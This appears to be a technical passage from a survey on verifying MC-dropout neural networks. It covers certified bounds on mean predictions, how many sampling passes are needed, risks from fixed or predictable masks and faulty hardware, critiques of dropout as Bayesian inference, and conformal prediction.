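In *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2024) approximate the distribution of a network's outputs by a mixture of Gaussians and prove a bound on the error, measured by the 2-Wasserstein distance. This distance is the square root of the smallest mean squared distance between random draws from the two distributions, over all ways of pairing the draws.

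The approximation repeats three operations at each layer:

1. **Discretise.** Replace the distribution of the values entering the ReLUs with a finite set of points. Each point gets the probability of all the values that are closest to it.
2. **Propagate.** Pass each point through the ReLUs and the next layer's random weights. With Gaussian weights, every point becomes a Gaussian, so the result is a mixture.
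3. **Merge.** Combine similar components so that their number doesn't grow out of control.

With a standard normal distribution and two points, the best positions are about $-0.80$ and $0.80$, and the distance is 0.60. More points reduce the error roughly in proportion to their number. The bound for the whole network follows from

$$\varepsilon_{k+1}=L_k\big(\varepsilon_k+\text{merging error}+\text{discretisation error}\big),\qquad \varepsilon_1=0,$$

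where $L_k$ limits how much the ReLUs and weights of layer $k$ can stretch distances. The bound can become as small as the user wants, though the number of points may grow exponentially with the width of a layer. It can also become very loose in a deep network, since the stretching factors multiply.

A small Wasserstein distance between the score distributions is enough to bound the change in the mean prediction, because a softmax probability changes by at most 0.354 times the distance that the scores move. If the Wasserstein distance is $\varepsilon$, the mean probabilities of each class differ by at most $0.354\,\varepsilon$. But the theorem covers only a finite set of inputs chosen in advance, and an attacker can choose any input between them.

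The method directly covers Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each unit's output by a Gaussian random number, usually with the same mean and variance as the rescaled zero-or-one mask in ordinary dropout. Even when the mean and variance match, a guarantee certified for Gaussian dropout can be false for ordinary masks. In the two-unit example at $x=1$, the score has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4 in both cases, but the mean probability of the correct class is about 0.65 with Gaussian dropout and 0.61 with masks. A guarantee of at least 0.64 would therefore hold only for Gaussian dropout.

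For other distributions, the method also discretises the weights and adds the resulting error to the bound. Dropout masks are already discrete, but there are too many to list, so Adams and colleagues merge them with a separate procedure. They tested three networks with dropout. The distances below are relative to the typical size of the scores:

| Network | Estimated distance, smallest mixture | Proved bound, merged to 10 | Merged to 100 | Merged to 10,000 |
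|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 layer of 64 units | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 64 units | 0.42 | 1.38 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with dropout, then a Gaussian layer | 0.27 | 180 | 180 | 145 |

A network whose scores are always zero is at a relative distance of 1 from the approximation. The bounds for the convolutional network are therefore useless, and the best bound for two MNIST layers is only slightly better. Even a relative distance of 0.36 may be too large. If the scores have a typical size of 10, the absolute distance could be 3.6, which would allow a mean probability to change by more than 1.

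Gaussian weights gave much better results. For an MNIST network with one layer of 128 units, the proved bound was 0.053 and the estimated distance was 0.0006. Adams and colleagues explain that dropout does worse because its outputs form many separate clusters, which a few Gaussians can't match. The steady improvement from 10 to 10,000 components on the smallest network supports this explanation and also shows how much computation a useful bound would take.

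### Why noise on the input gives a certificate

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and reports the most common predicted class. Unlike the other methods, it can give a guarantee without bounding the values inside the network.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction and the network predicts the correct class with probability $q$ around an image $x$. An attacker moves the image by a distance $d$. The two clouds of noisy images overlap, and the network treats an image in the overlap the same way whichever cloud it came from. The worst case is a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's move, so the new probability is at least

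$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)-d/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $q=0.75$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $d=0.25$, the bound is 0.57, so the decision stays the same.

Masks on hidden units provide no such overlap. For example, a network with one hidden unit and a keep probability of 0.5 could have the score $-5+2m\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Kx)$. Its mean probability of a positive decision is 0.007 at $x=0$ and 0.50 at $x=10/K$. Increasing $K$ brings these two inputs arbitrarily close together without changing the mask distribution. Any guarantee therefore has to depend on the weights.

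The number of masked values that an attack changes determines how much protection the masks give. If an attack changes $k$ of them, a mask hides it completely when it drops all $k$, which happens with probability $(1-p)^k$. The other masks can change the prediction by at most 1, so the mean prediction changes by at most

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A slight change to every pixel usually changes most hidden units. With 128 changed units and a keep probability of 0.8, the formula gives a number indistinguishable from 1, so it provides no useful guarantee.

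The same formula becomes useful when the masks apply to the input and the attacker can change only a few pixels. Randomised ablation works this way, hiding most of the image on every pass. If each pixel has a 5% chance of staying visible, an attack on five pixels can change the mean prediction by at most $1-0.95^5=0.23$. A correct class with a mean probability of 0.74 therefore stays above one half, however much those five pixels change. There are too many masks to average over exactly, so the tester has to estimate the mean probability from samples, which makes the guarantee statistical.

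Ordinary dropout on the input usually keeps most of the pixels, so it hides too little for this to work. With a keep probability of 0.8, changing a single pixel could move the mean prediction by 0.8. Ablation also doesn't help against small changes to every pixel, since almost every mask leaves some changed pixels visible.

The table compares the methods by what they assume and prove:

| Method | Source of randomness | What it proves | Tested with dropout masks? |
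|---|---|---|---|
| Weight boxes (Wicker and colleagues) | Gaussian weights or a finite list of networks | Bounds on $P_{\text{net}}$ and the mean prediction over a region | No |
| Expanding boxes (Batten and colleagues) | Any weights for PIE, continuous weights for GIE | Lower bound on $P_{\text{net}}$ | No |
| *BNN-DP* (Adams and colleagues) | Gaussian weights | Bounds on the mean prediction over a region | Partly, in convolutional layers |
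| Certified training | Gaussian weights in the traffic-sign test | Nothing by itself, but makes certificates easier to obtain | No known test |
| Safe weight sets | Posterior restricted to safe weights | Safe control for an unlimited time | No known test |
| Gaussian mixtures (Adams and colleagues) | Gaussian weights, or others with an extra error term | Distance between output distributions at chosen inputs | Yes, on three networks |
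| Randomised smoothing | Gaussian noise on the input | Same decision within a distance of the input | Does not apply |
| Randomised ablation | Masks on the input | Same decision when few pixels change | Input masks only |

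## Does a certificate for the average cover what a deployed system outputs?

A certificate for the mean prediction covers the average over all masks, but a deployed system averages only the $T$ masks it draws. So a particular run can give the wrong answer even when the mean is correct everywhere in the input region.

In the two-unit example at $x=1$, one of the two worst inputs, each pass gives the correct class a probability of 0.269 or 0.953, with equal chances. The mean prediction is 0.611, which is correct. If $k$ of the $T$ passes give the higher value, the finite-pass prediction is

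$$\bar p_T(1)=0.269+0.684\,\frac{k}{T},$$

and it exceeds one half only if $k/T$ is above 0.338. Ten passes therefore fail when at most three of them give the higher value. The probability of this is $(1+10+45+120)/1024=176/1024$, or about 17%. A hundred passes fail with a probability of about 0.04%.

An extra pass can even make errors more common. Going from two passes to three raises the error rate from a quarter to a half, because one good pass is enough out of two but not quite enough out of three.

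### How many passes does a certified margin require?

Suppose a certificate shows that the mean probability of the correct class is at least $c$ throughout the region, with $c>1/2$, and that bound propagation keeps the probability from any single pass between $a$ and $b$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, for each input $x'$ in the region,

$$\Pr\big[\bar p_T(x')\le\tfrac12\big]\;\le\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2T(c-\frac12)^2}{(b-a)^2}\Big).$$

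To keep this below $\gamma$, the system needs

$$T\;\ge\;\frac{(b-a)^2\ln(1/\gamma)}{2(c-\frac12)^2}.$$

For the two-unit network, with $c=0.611$ and outputs between 0.269 and 0.953, 264 passes bring the bound down to one in a million. An engineer who knows only that probabilities lie between 0 and 1 would need 564. The exact binomial calculation gives roughly 220, so using the inequality adds only about 44 passes here.

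The number of passes $T$ depends much more on the certified margin than on the error probability $\gamma$. For $\gamma$ of one in a million, using only the fact that each output lies between 0 and 1, a certified mean $c$ of 0.51 requires about 69,000 passes, while a mean of 0.9 requires 44. A sharper form of the inequality bounds the error probability by $(4c(1-c))^{T/2}$, which reduces the 44 to 28. With ten classes, let $\Delta$ be the smallest certified gap between the mean probability of the correct class and that of any wrong class. Summing the error bounds over the nine wrong classes gives $T\ge 2\ln(9/\gamma)/\Delta^2$.

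Together, the certificate and the inequality prove that, for any input the attacker picks from the region, a run with fresh masks is wrong with probability at most $\gamma$. The proof uses no test data. Here $\gamma$ bounds the risk of an unlucky draw of masks in each future run, whereas a statistical guarantee obtained by sampling masks could be wrong about the network itself. If $\gamma$ is one in a million, the expected number of errors over a million queries is at most one.

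Low-confidence requirements can take many more passes to meet. At $x=0$ the mean prediction of 0.671 satisfies a confidence limit of 0.7, but a single pass always breaks that limit, and two passes break it 62.5% of the time. Reducing the risk to one in a million takes about 3,800 passes by Hoeffding's inequality, because the margin is only 0.029. The published dropout certificates all concern confidence on unfamiliar images, so their users would have to do this calculation before relying on them.

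Uncertainty scores can also be slow to stabilize. In a regression example from *Dropout Strikes Back* (2020), the log-likelihood needed several hundred MC-dropout passes to converge.

All of this assumes that the system averages probabilities. Some systems take a majority vote instead, including the chip design that *MC-CIM* (Shukla, Nasrin and colleagues, 2021) proposes for small drones. At $x=1$ half the sampled networks vote for the wrong class, so the majority is as likely to be wrong as right, however many passes the system runs. A certificate also covers voting if it proves that the mean is above 0.75, because more than half of the sampled networks must then be correct at every input.

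### Fresh, kept and predictable masks

Hoeffding's inequality applies to an input chosen without knowledge of the masks. If the system draws new masks for every query, the bound holds even when an attacker has studied all the earlier answers, because those answers contain no information about the next draw.

A system that draws $T$ masks once and keeps them is a fixed function. An attacker can try inputs until one gives a wrong answer, then reuse that input. The relevant quantity is therefore the probability, over the draw of masks, that the kept set fails on at least one input in the region.

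For the two-unit network, this probability is $1-(1-q)^2$, where $q$ is the probability that a set of kept masks fails at one given end of the region. The average over any such set is lowest at one of the two ends. At $x=1$ the average depends only on how many masks keep the first unit, and at $x=-1$ only on how many keep the second. These two counts are independent.

| Passes $T$ | Fresh masks: wrong at $x=1$ | Kept masks: wrong somewhere |
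|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 17% | 31% |
| 30 | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 0.09% |

With one kept mask, the last column is one minus per-network robustness. For larger $T$ the risk roughly doubles, because the region has two worst inputs. An image region can have far more. Covering it with a grid and adding up the risk at every grid point would involve $10^{784}$ points, given ten values for each of 784 pixels. The logarithm in the formula for $T$ would then rise from 14 to about 1,800, and the system would need about 130 times as many passes, even before allowing for changes between grid points.

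A predictable random seed can be worse than keeping one set of masks for all queries. If the attacker can compute the masks for every coming query, each query offers a new set that may have a weak spot. With ten passes on the two-unit network, 31% of sets have one, so the chance of finding at least one in ten queries is about 98%. Resetting to the same seed before every query is equivalent to keeping one set of masks. Guarantees based on sampling also depend on a trustworthy random number generator, and *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) shows that standard randomness tests can miss a bad one.

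### Verifying a fixed set of masks

If the masks are fixed, the finite-pass prediction is the output of one deterministic network, made of $T$ sampled networks that run side by side on the same input. An ordinary verifier can in principle check this network over the whole region without reasoning about the dropout distribution, and the result holds even against an attacker who knows every mask.

The obstacle is the size of the combined network. Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) faced the same problem with sets of separately trained networks in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*. Combining $k$ networks gives one about $k$ times as large, and verification gets exponentially harder with size. They found verifying the combined network infeasible even for fairly small networks, so they verified pairs instead, searching each region for an input that both networks get wrong. They used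 the results to choose which networks to combine.

If checking every pair of networks shows that no two can be wrong on the same input, a vote among three or more is always right, because at most one is wrong on any given input. The average can still be wrong, because a single confidently wrong network can outweigh several that are barely correct.

Dropout networks have an advantage here because all the copies share their weights. The VGG networks from the out-of-distribution experiments drop units only right before the final scores. Everything before the dropout is the same in every pass, so 50 masks and ten classes add 500 linear scores and no new ReLUs. The verifier still has to bound an average of 50 softmax outputs, but the network isn't 50 times as large. The telescope classifier has dropout in every block, so it benefits much less from sharing.

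An engineer who uses a fixed set of masks can also choose a good set. In the two-unit network, one such set contains the mask that keeps only the first unit and the mask that keeps only the second. Each of these sampled networks fails on part of the region, but their average never falls below 0.611, which is also the worst case for the full distribution. The two networks still disagree at the ends of the region, so there is still a spread in the outputs.

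### Dropout with a short list of masks

Two published designs use a short list of masks from the start of training, though for better uncertainty estimates and not for verification.

In *Controlled Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation*, Hasan, Khosravi and colleagues (2022) draw a few random masks for each layer, store them, and pick one per layer at random in every pass. Their MNIST network had 20 masks for each of two layers, which allows 400 combinations, but they ran 100 random passes per image, so some sampling error remains. Running all 400 combinations once would remove it but would take four times as many passes.

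In a comparison over 20 training runs, controlled dropout labelled more of its correct predictions as certain than ordinary MC dropout did at a strict uncertainty threshold. But it flagged a slightly smaller share of its wrong predictions as uncertain, which is the more important measure for safety. Hasan and colleagues say that moving the threshold gives controlled dropout a slight lead on this measure too, at equal accuracy. They chose the number of stored masks arbitrarily and did not study its effect.

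Masksembles, which Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, goes further by running each stored mask exactly once per input. The output is then the exact average over all the masks the system uses, so there is no gap between the mean prediction and the finite-pass prediction.

Masksembles also controls how much the masks overlap. The overlap between two masks is the number of units both keep, divided by the number that at least one keeps. With a scale setting $S$, it is approximately $1/(2S-1)$, so $S=2$ gives one third. Two random masks also overlap by about a third with a keep probability of 0.5, and by two thirds with a keep probability of 0.8. Durasov and colleagues blame this overlap for MC dropout's tendency to underestimate uncertainty, since similar masks give similar predictions. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Masksembles beat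 MC dropout on accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar images, and roughly matched separately trained ensembles.

Their illustrations use as few as four masks, and verifying a network four times the original size is far more realistic than verifying one 50 times the size. Neither paper tries to verify its networks.

### When the hardware does not produce the assumed masks

Chip designers may also store masks to save energy. Shukla and colleagues point out that consecutive passes share much of their arithmetic, and that a list of masks prepared in advance can be ordered to maximize this sharing. For 100 passes through a layer with ten inputs and ten outputs, this saved about 80% of the multiplications. Storing masks also makes an on-chip random number generator unnecessary, and they suggest that 10 to 30 masks are enough for many applications. An engineer who adopts this method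 replaces fresh masks with stored ones, and so needs to verify the stored set.

Chips that do draw fresh masks may draw them from the wrong distribution. In the same study, 100 simulated generators were supposed to produce ones with a probability of 0.5, but their actual probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.35 without calibration and 0.058 with it. Shukla and colleagues consider the calibrated generators good enough, because even large simulated biases hardly changed their network's uncertainty on rotated digits.

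This evidence describes typical behaviour, but a certificate has to hold at the worst input. If the true keep probability of the first unit is $r$, the two-unit network's mean prediction at $x=1$ is $0.269+0.684\,r$, which falls below one half when $r<0.338$. This threshold is 2.8 standard deviations below the target keep probability for a calibrated generator, but less than half a standard deviation below it for an uncalibrated one. A careful certificate would cover a range of keep probabilities. The functional Lagrangian with linear multipliers could do this easily, since each layer's average is linear in every keep probability and the worst case is at one end of the range.

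Hardware faults are harder to allow for. Ahmed, Danouchi and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Spintronics Implemented Monte Carlo Dropout-Based Bayesian Neural Networks*, simulated faults in chips that store weights and generate masks with tiny magnetic devices. Accuracy held up at fault rates of up to 20% in the dropout circuits, but in two of the three designs some faults made the network overconfident. If all layers share one dropout circuit and it gets stuck, every pass is identical and the reported uncertainty is zero. An accuracy test could easily miss this. In the two-unit network, for example, a circuit stuck at "keep" gives the correct class a probability of 0.953 at every input.

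One proposed self-test runs stored training images through the chip and raises an alarm when the uncertainty leaves its normal range. It detected all the critical dropout faults in simulations. The normal range has to be fairly wide because the uncertainty varies each time even a fault-free chip repeats the same 20-pass prediction.

Some circuits save space by making the random bits depend on each other:

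- *An Efficient Hardware-Oriented Dropout Algorithm* (2019) produces new masks by rotating a stored one. A mask with 128 entries has at most 128 rotations, all of which keep the same number of units. The passes are not independent draws from the dropout distribution, so Hoeffding's inequality in the form above doesn't apply, but the list is short enough to treat as a fixed set.
- *High-Performance FPGA-based Accelerator for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) uses shift registers whose sequence would take 1,500 years to repeat. The sequence is still deterministic, so anyone who knows the starting state can compute every mask.
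- *Scale-Dropout* (2023) uses a single random bit per layer, which decides whether to replace that layer's scaling factors with ones. Ten such layers give only 1,024 sampled networks, few enough to list. Manufacturing differences typically shift the dropout probability by 3 to 10%.

A certificate's reliability therefore depends on how accurately it describes the mask generator. For fresh masks, the description must include the probability of each mask and the independence of the passes.

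### Could a single pass be accurate everywhere?

It would no longer matter whether masks are fresh or kept if almost every sampled network were accurate on the whole region. Such networks can be built. In *Universal Approximation in Dropout Neural Networks*, Manita, Peletier and colleagues (2020) proved that, for any continuous function on the unit cube and any error $\varepsilon>0$, some ReLU network with weight dropout stays within $\varepsilon$ of the function at every input at once, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ over the masks. The network is also accurate when its random bits are replaced by their averages. Earlier that year, Foong and colleagues had proved a similar result for ReLU networks with unit dropout.

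In one of their proofs, Manita and colleagues start from an ordinary network that approximates the function. They build a larger dropout network whose average output exactly matches the ordinary network's output, then run many independent copies side by side to reduce the variance. Their theorem shows that a suitable network exists but gives no bound on its size.

Yao (2026), in *Approximation Property of Dropout Neural Networks*, supplies such a bound. The model is weight dropout in which every connection, including those into the output, has its own random bit and survives with probability $p$. Biases are never dropped, and the designer fixes the weights before the masks are drawn. The requirement is

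$$\Pr\Big[\sup_{x\in[0,1]^d}|F(x;m)-f(x)|\le\varepsilon\Big]\ge1-\delta,$$

so one mask has to work for all inputs, as in per-network robustness. Even for the simple function $f(x)=(1+x_1)/2$, the number of connections into the output must be at least

$$\frac{1-p}{2^{19}\,p\,\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac1\delta.$$

More layers or larger weights don't help. The theorem requires $\delta<\min\{1/2,\,1-p\}$ and $\varepsilon\le\min\{1/1024,\,(1-p)/(512p)\}$. The theorem limits $\delta$ because a network with a single random connection can compute this function exactly whenever the connection survives, which happens with probability $p$.

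A rough calculation explains the $1/\varepsilon^2$. The output has to rise by one half as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1. If $m$ connections contribute equally to this rise and each survives with probability $p$, the variance of the total is $(1-p)/(4pm)$. Reducing the standard deviation to $\varepsilon$ takes $m=(1-p)/(4p\varepsilon^2)$ connections, or 2,500 for $p=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. Yao's proof needs more than this calculation, because a designer may choose unequal weights and a large variance alone doesn't make failure likely.

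Yao also gives a construction with the same dependence on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, so the rate is right for a fixed $p$, but the constants are far apart. With $p=0.5$, $\varepsilon=1/1024$ and $\delta=0.01$, the lower bound is ten connections, while the construction uses about 17 million hidden units. The theorem is therefore useful for predicting how the number of connections scales (halving the error takes four times as many), but not for sizing an actual network.

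The result also applies to averages, because averaging the raw outputs of $T$ independent passes is equivalent to running one dropout network with $T$ times as many output connections. The bound therefore applies to the product of passes and connections, so a designer can make the network wider or run it more often but can't avoid the $1/\varepsilon^2$ factor. Yao assumes weight dropout, but the proof of this bound uses only the random bits on the output connections. In a network with one output, dropping units in the last hidden layer produces the same bits, so the bound should also hold for unit dropout in that layer.

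Besides making the network larger, such redundancy leaves almost no spread between its passes. In these theorems, every pass is within $\varepsilon$ of the same function on the entire input space, so the spread could no longer flag unfamiliar inputs.

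## Does a guarantee over masks show that the uncertainty is right?

Every certificate takes the dropout distribution as given. In the two-unit example, with the same weights, the lowest mean probability of the correct class is 0.611 when the keep probability is 0.5 and 0.708 when it is 0.8. A verifier could prove either bound, but they differ only because the engineer chose a different keep probability.

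Whether 61% is a sensible degree of confidence depends on how well the masks represent what the network doesn't know. The main reason to think they represent it well is Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian argument. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) warn that common approximations, including MC dropout, may give uncertainty estimates very different from those of the Bayesian model, which could cause harm in safety-critical uses. A correct proof about such estimates would add to people's unwarranted confidence in them.

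### Does the spread shrink as data accumulate?

Uncertainty that comes from a lack of data should fall as the data grow. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, checked this on a model simple enough to solve by hand, correcting a calculation that Ian Osband published in 2016. The model has $K$ weights and no input, and its output $f$ is the sum of the weights that the mask keeps. It learns to predict a list of numbers whose average is $\bar y$. If all the weights converge to the same value $w$, minimising the squared error gives

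$$w=\frac{\bar y}{Kp+1-p},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(f)=\frac{Kp(1-p)\,\bar y^2}{(Kp+1-p)^2}.$$

The formula for the variance includes the keep probability $p$ and the model size $K$, but not the number of training examples or their noise. Doubling $K$ roughly halves the variance.

Verdoja and Kyrki trained the model with $K=500$ on 3,200 numbers averaging 10. The formula predicts a variance of 0.050 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at a rate of 0.5. At those rates, they measured variances of 0.058 and 0.214 when the numbers had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 and 0.249 when the standard deviation was 10. A textbook Bayesian estimate of the average would have a variance of about 0.0003 with a standard deviation of 1 and 0.031 with a standard deviation of 10, a hundredfold difference.

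The paper attributes the gaps between formula and measurement to sampling noise. But each measurement used a million passes, which should determine the variance to well within 1%. More likely, training on noisy numbers left the 500 weights slightly unequal, which raises the variance.

Because of the factor $\bar y^2$, the spread depends on where the measurement scale has its zero. For temperatures averaging 10 °C and a dropout rate of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.45 degrees. If the same temperatures are recorded in kelvins, they average 283 and the standard deviation becomes 12.6 degrees. A bias in the last layer can remove this effect, but it can also remove the spread. When Verdoja and Kyrki trained a larger network with such a bias on noisy data with a constant average, the bias took on the average value and the weights went to zero, which left no spread at all.

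Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for any architecture. Copying every training example a thousand times leaves the average loss unchanged, so training arrives at the same dropout distribution. They call the result "somewhat contrived". It also assumes a fixed penalty on the weights, but Foong and colleagues point out that a fixed prior requires a smaller penalty as the dataset grows. With the smaller penalty, copying the data would change the weights but still not the dropout rate.

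One reply is to learn the dropout rate. In *Concrete Dropout* (2017), Gal, Hron and Kendall replace the masks' zeros and ones with continuous values during training, so that gradient descent can adjust the rate along with the weights. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation but note that it gives no guarantee on the remaining error.

Many users still pick the dropout rate by hand, often for accuracy. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) searched over rates, found the highest accuracy between 8% and 18%, and chose 12.5%. If the weights stay fixed and only one layer has dropout, the variance of the scores is proportional to $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit. The variance is therefore 2.5 times as large at a dropout rate of 18% as at 8%. Accuracy alone is a weak reason to prefer one variance to the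 other.

Real networks don't follow the simple model exactly. When Grefsrud and colleagues increased the training set from 250 to 10,000 points, MC dropout's average spread on familiar inputs fell or stayed the same. The spread was roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$, where $\bar p$ is the mean probability, so it added little information beyond the mean. Far from the data, the spread was near zero regardless of the size of the training set. If all class probabilities from 0 to 1 were equally plausible there, the standard deviation would be 0.289.

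### Is the dropout distribution a posterior?

The Bayesian argument treats training as a search for the dropout distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) shows that this divergence is undefined. If a weight has a trained value of 2, a keep probability of 0.5 and no rescaling, dropout puts half the probability on exactly 0 and half on exactly 2. A posterior with a smooth density gives each of those exact values a probability of zero. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so computing it would require dividing by zero.

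Earlier remedies added a little noise around each value or rounded the weights to a finite grid. Hron and colleagues prove that both remedies lead to the same limit, which they call the quasi-KL divergence. Training therefore has a definite objective, though not the standard one for variational inference. Their other main objection is to a prior whose total probability is infinite, but it applies to a Gaussian form of dropout, not to MC dropout.

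Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues go further in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) and call the method "essentially non-Bayesian". They tested it on a regression model with ten weights, for which the exact posterior has a formula. Dropout produced 1,024 possible functions, none of them the true one, and its KL divergence from the posterior was infinite. Five Gaussian approximations had divergences between 0.8 and 4.2.

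The objection that MC dropout gives the true model a probability of zero is weaker than it sounds, because a Gaussian also gives any single set of weights a probability of zero, although its density there is positive. A list of networks sampled by HMC also consists of isolated points, yet its averages can be close to those of the posterior. Whether the points are in the right places matters more.

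Le Folgoc and colleagues object more strongly to where dropout puts its probability. If two weights have trained values of 2 and 3, dropout puts all its probability on $(2,3)$, $(2,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(0,0)$. If the data determine both weights precisely, the posterior concentrates near $(2,3)$, but dropout with a keep probability of 0.5 still leaves three quarters of its probability on the other points. They suggest a different reading, in which every weight has an on-off switch. On this reading, training finds a single best value for each weight but doesn't update the probability that its switch is on, so a certificate averages over switches using probabilities set before any data arrived.

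### Uncertainty between two clusters of data

A distribution over weights can look wrong and still give good predictions, so Foong and colleagues compare the predictions themselves. They prove that the output variance under MC dropout is a convex function of the input for any fully connected network with one hidden ReLU layer, one output and no dropout on the inputs.

The variance formula used earlier for quadratic multipliers gives a variance of $(1-p)/p$ times the sum of $w_i^2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i(x))^2$ over the hidden units. Here $a_i(x)$ is the value entering unit $i$, and $w_i$ is the trained weight from that unit to the output. Each $a_i$ is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant, and the squared ReLU is zero for negative inputs and curves upward for positive ones, so each $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i(x))^2$ is convex in $x$. The variance is a sum of these terms with nonnegative coefficients,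 so it is convex too.

A convex function never exceeds the larger of its two end values on a straight line between two inputs. If the variance is low at two clusters of training data, it must therefore be low everywhere between them, even where there is no data. Better training or a different prior can't change this.

In the two-unit example, the variance of the score is $2+2x^2$. Suppose the training data lie near $x=-1$ and $x=1$. Uncertainty should be greatest in the gap between them, but the variance is 2 at $x=0$ and 4 at $x=\pm1$. The mean probability of the correct class is also highest at $x=0$, where it is 0.671.

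Convexity also makes the variance unusually easy to verify. A standard solver can find the exact minimum of a convex function over a box of inputs, so an engineer could quickly prove that the variance of these networks never falls below a required level. For the two-unit network, the solver would report a minimum of 2, but the proof would not show that this minimum lies where the data are missing.

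The theorem applies to raw outputs, so it matters most for regression. In a classifier, the spread of the probabilities can rise in the gap between two clusters even though the variance of the scores cannot. For example, if the clusters belong to different classes, the mean score might run from −6 at one to 6 at the other. With a moderate variance in the scores, almost every pass gives a probability near 0 at the first cluster and near 1 at the second. Halfway between them the mean score is near zero, and the same variance produces probabilities that differ widely from pass to pass.

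Exact Bayesian inference might have had the same defect, as it does in linear regression, where the variance is also convex. Foong and colleagues tested this on two clusters of points in a plane, using networks with 50 hidden units. They compared MC dropout with HMC and with a Gaussian process, which allows exact inference and matches the network in the limit of infinite width. HMC and the Gaussian process gave nearly identical results, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. MC dropout gave no more uncertainty between the clusters than at them, so the defect comes from the approximation.

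### Do deeper networks solve the problem?

The restriction disappears with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that for any continuous mean function, any continuous non-negative variance function and any dropout rate between 0 and 1, some MC-dropout network of this depth approximates both functions as closely as desired on a bounded region. The result again requires that the inputs are not dropped.

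Training doesn't necessarily find such a network. Foong and colleagues compared the Gaussian process's standard deviation with MC dropout's at 300 points on the line between the clusters. In the gap, the Gaussian process's standard deviation often reached about 10 times MC dropout's, and adding layers did not help. Even when they started from a network with the right mean and variance, further training removed the extra uncertainty in the gap, so the training objective is at least partly responsible for the underestimate.

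They also used the variance to make decisions. A model of a ship's propulsion system started with five labelled examples and then requested 50 more, each time choosing the example with the highest variance. If the variance reflects what the model doesn't know, this should work better than choosing at random. The table gives the root-mean-square error on test data, on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 1:

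| Hidden layers | MC dropout, highest variance | MC dropout, random | Gaussian process, highest variance | Gaussian process, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Choosing training points by MC dropout's variance tripled the error with one hidden layer and reduced it slightly with three or four. Choosing them by the Gaussian process's variance reduced the error by a factor of three or more at every depth. Foong and colleagues chose this dataset because active learning had already failed on it, and they consider the problem most relevant to regression with few input variables.

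MC dropout has a better record on image classification. Mitros and Mac Namee (2019), in *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation*, compared three architectures with and without MC dropout on three datasets. MC dropout lowered the calibration error in seven of the nine comparisons, including VGG16 on CIFAR-10, where it fell from 0.068 to 0.042. The error rose for the two deeper networks on the same dataset, from 0.031 to 0.034 and from 0.020 to 0.026. MC dropout also improved the calibration of the 2026 telescope classifier.

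These results are good reasons to use MC dropout on familiar data, whether or not the Bayesian argument holds. Foong and colleagues consider it an open question how much of this success comes from any resemblance to the exact posterior. If the resemblance is poor, good calibration on one set of images is weak evidence of good calibration on other kinds of input.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adjusts a model's uncertainty estimates with labelled data, and its guarantee holds even if the original estimates are wrong. With MC dropout, a common version for regression has four steps:

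1. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Run $T$ passes on each example, compute the mean $\mu(x_i)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x_i)$, and calculate the score $r_i=|y_i-\mu(x_i)|/\sigma(x_i)$.
3. Let $q$ be the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of misses.
4. For a new input $x$, report the interval $\mu(x)\pm q\,\sigma(x)$.

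The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big[\,y_{\text{new}}\in\mu(x_{\text{new}})\pm q\,\sigma(x_{\text{new}})\,\big]\ge1-\alpha.$$

It requires the new example and the $n$ old ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores. With $n=99$ and $\alpha=0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest old score, and the new score is no larger than $q$ with probability at least 90%.

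The scores come from the $T$ passes that the system actually runs, so the difference between the exact average and the finite-pass prediction doesn't matter. If MC dropout reports half the right standard deviation everywhere, $q$ will be about twice as large, which corrects the error.

*Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (2024) applies conformal prediction to 20 passes at a dropout rate of 0.1. It states that the spread of the passes is not equivalent to exact Bayesian inference and that uncorrected intervals may miss their stated coverage. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensing via Conformalized Neural Operators* (2025), which includes predictions of cosmic radiation doses, computes a separate $q$ for each output location. The guarantee then holds for each location separately, and the chance that all the intervals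 are right at once may be much lower.

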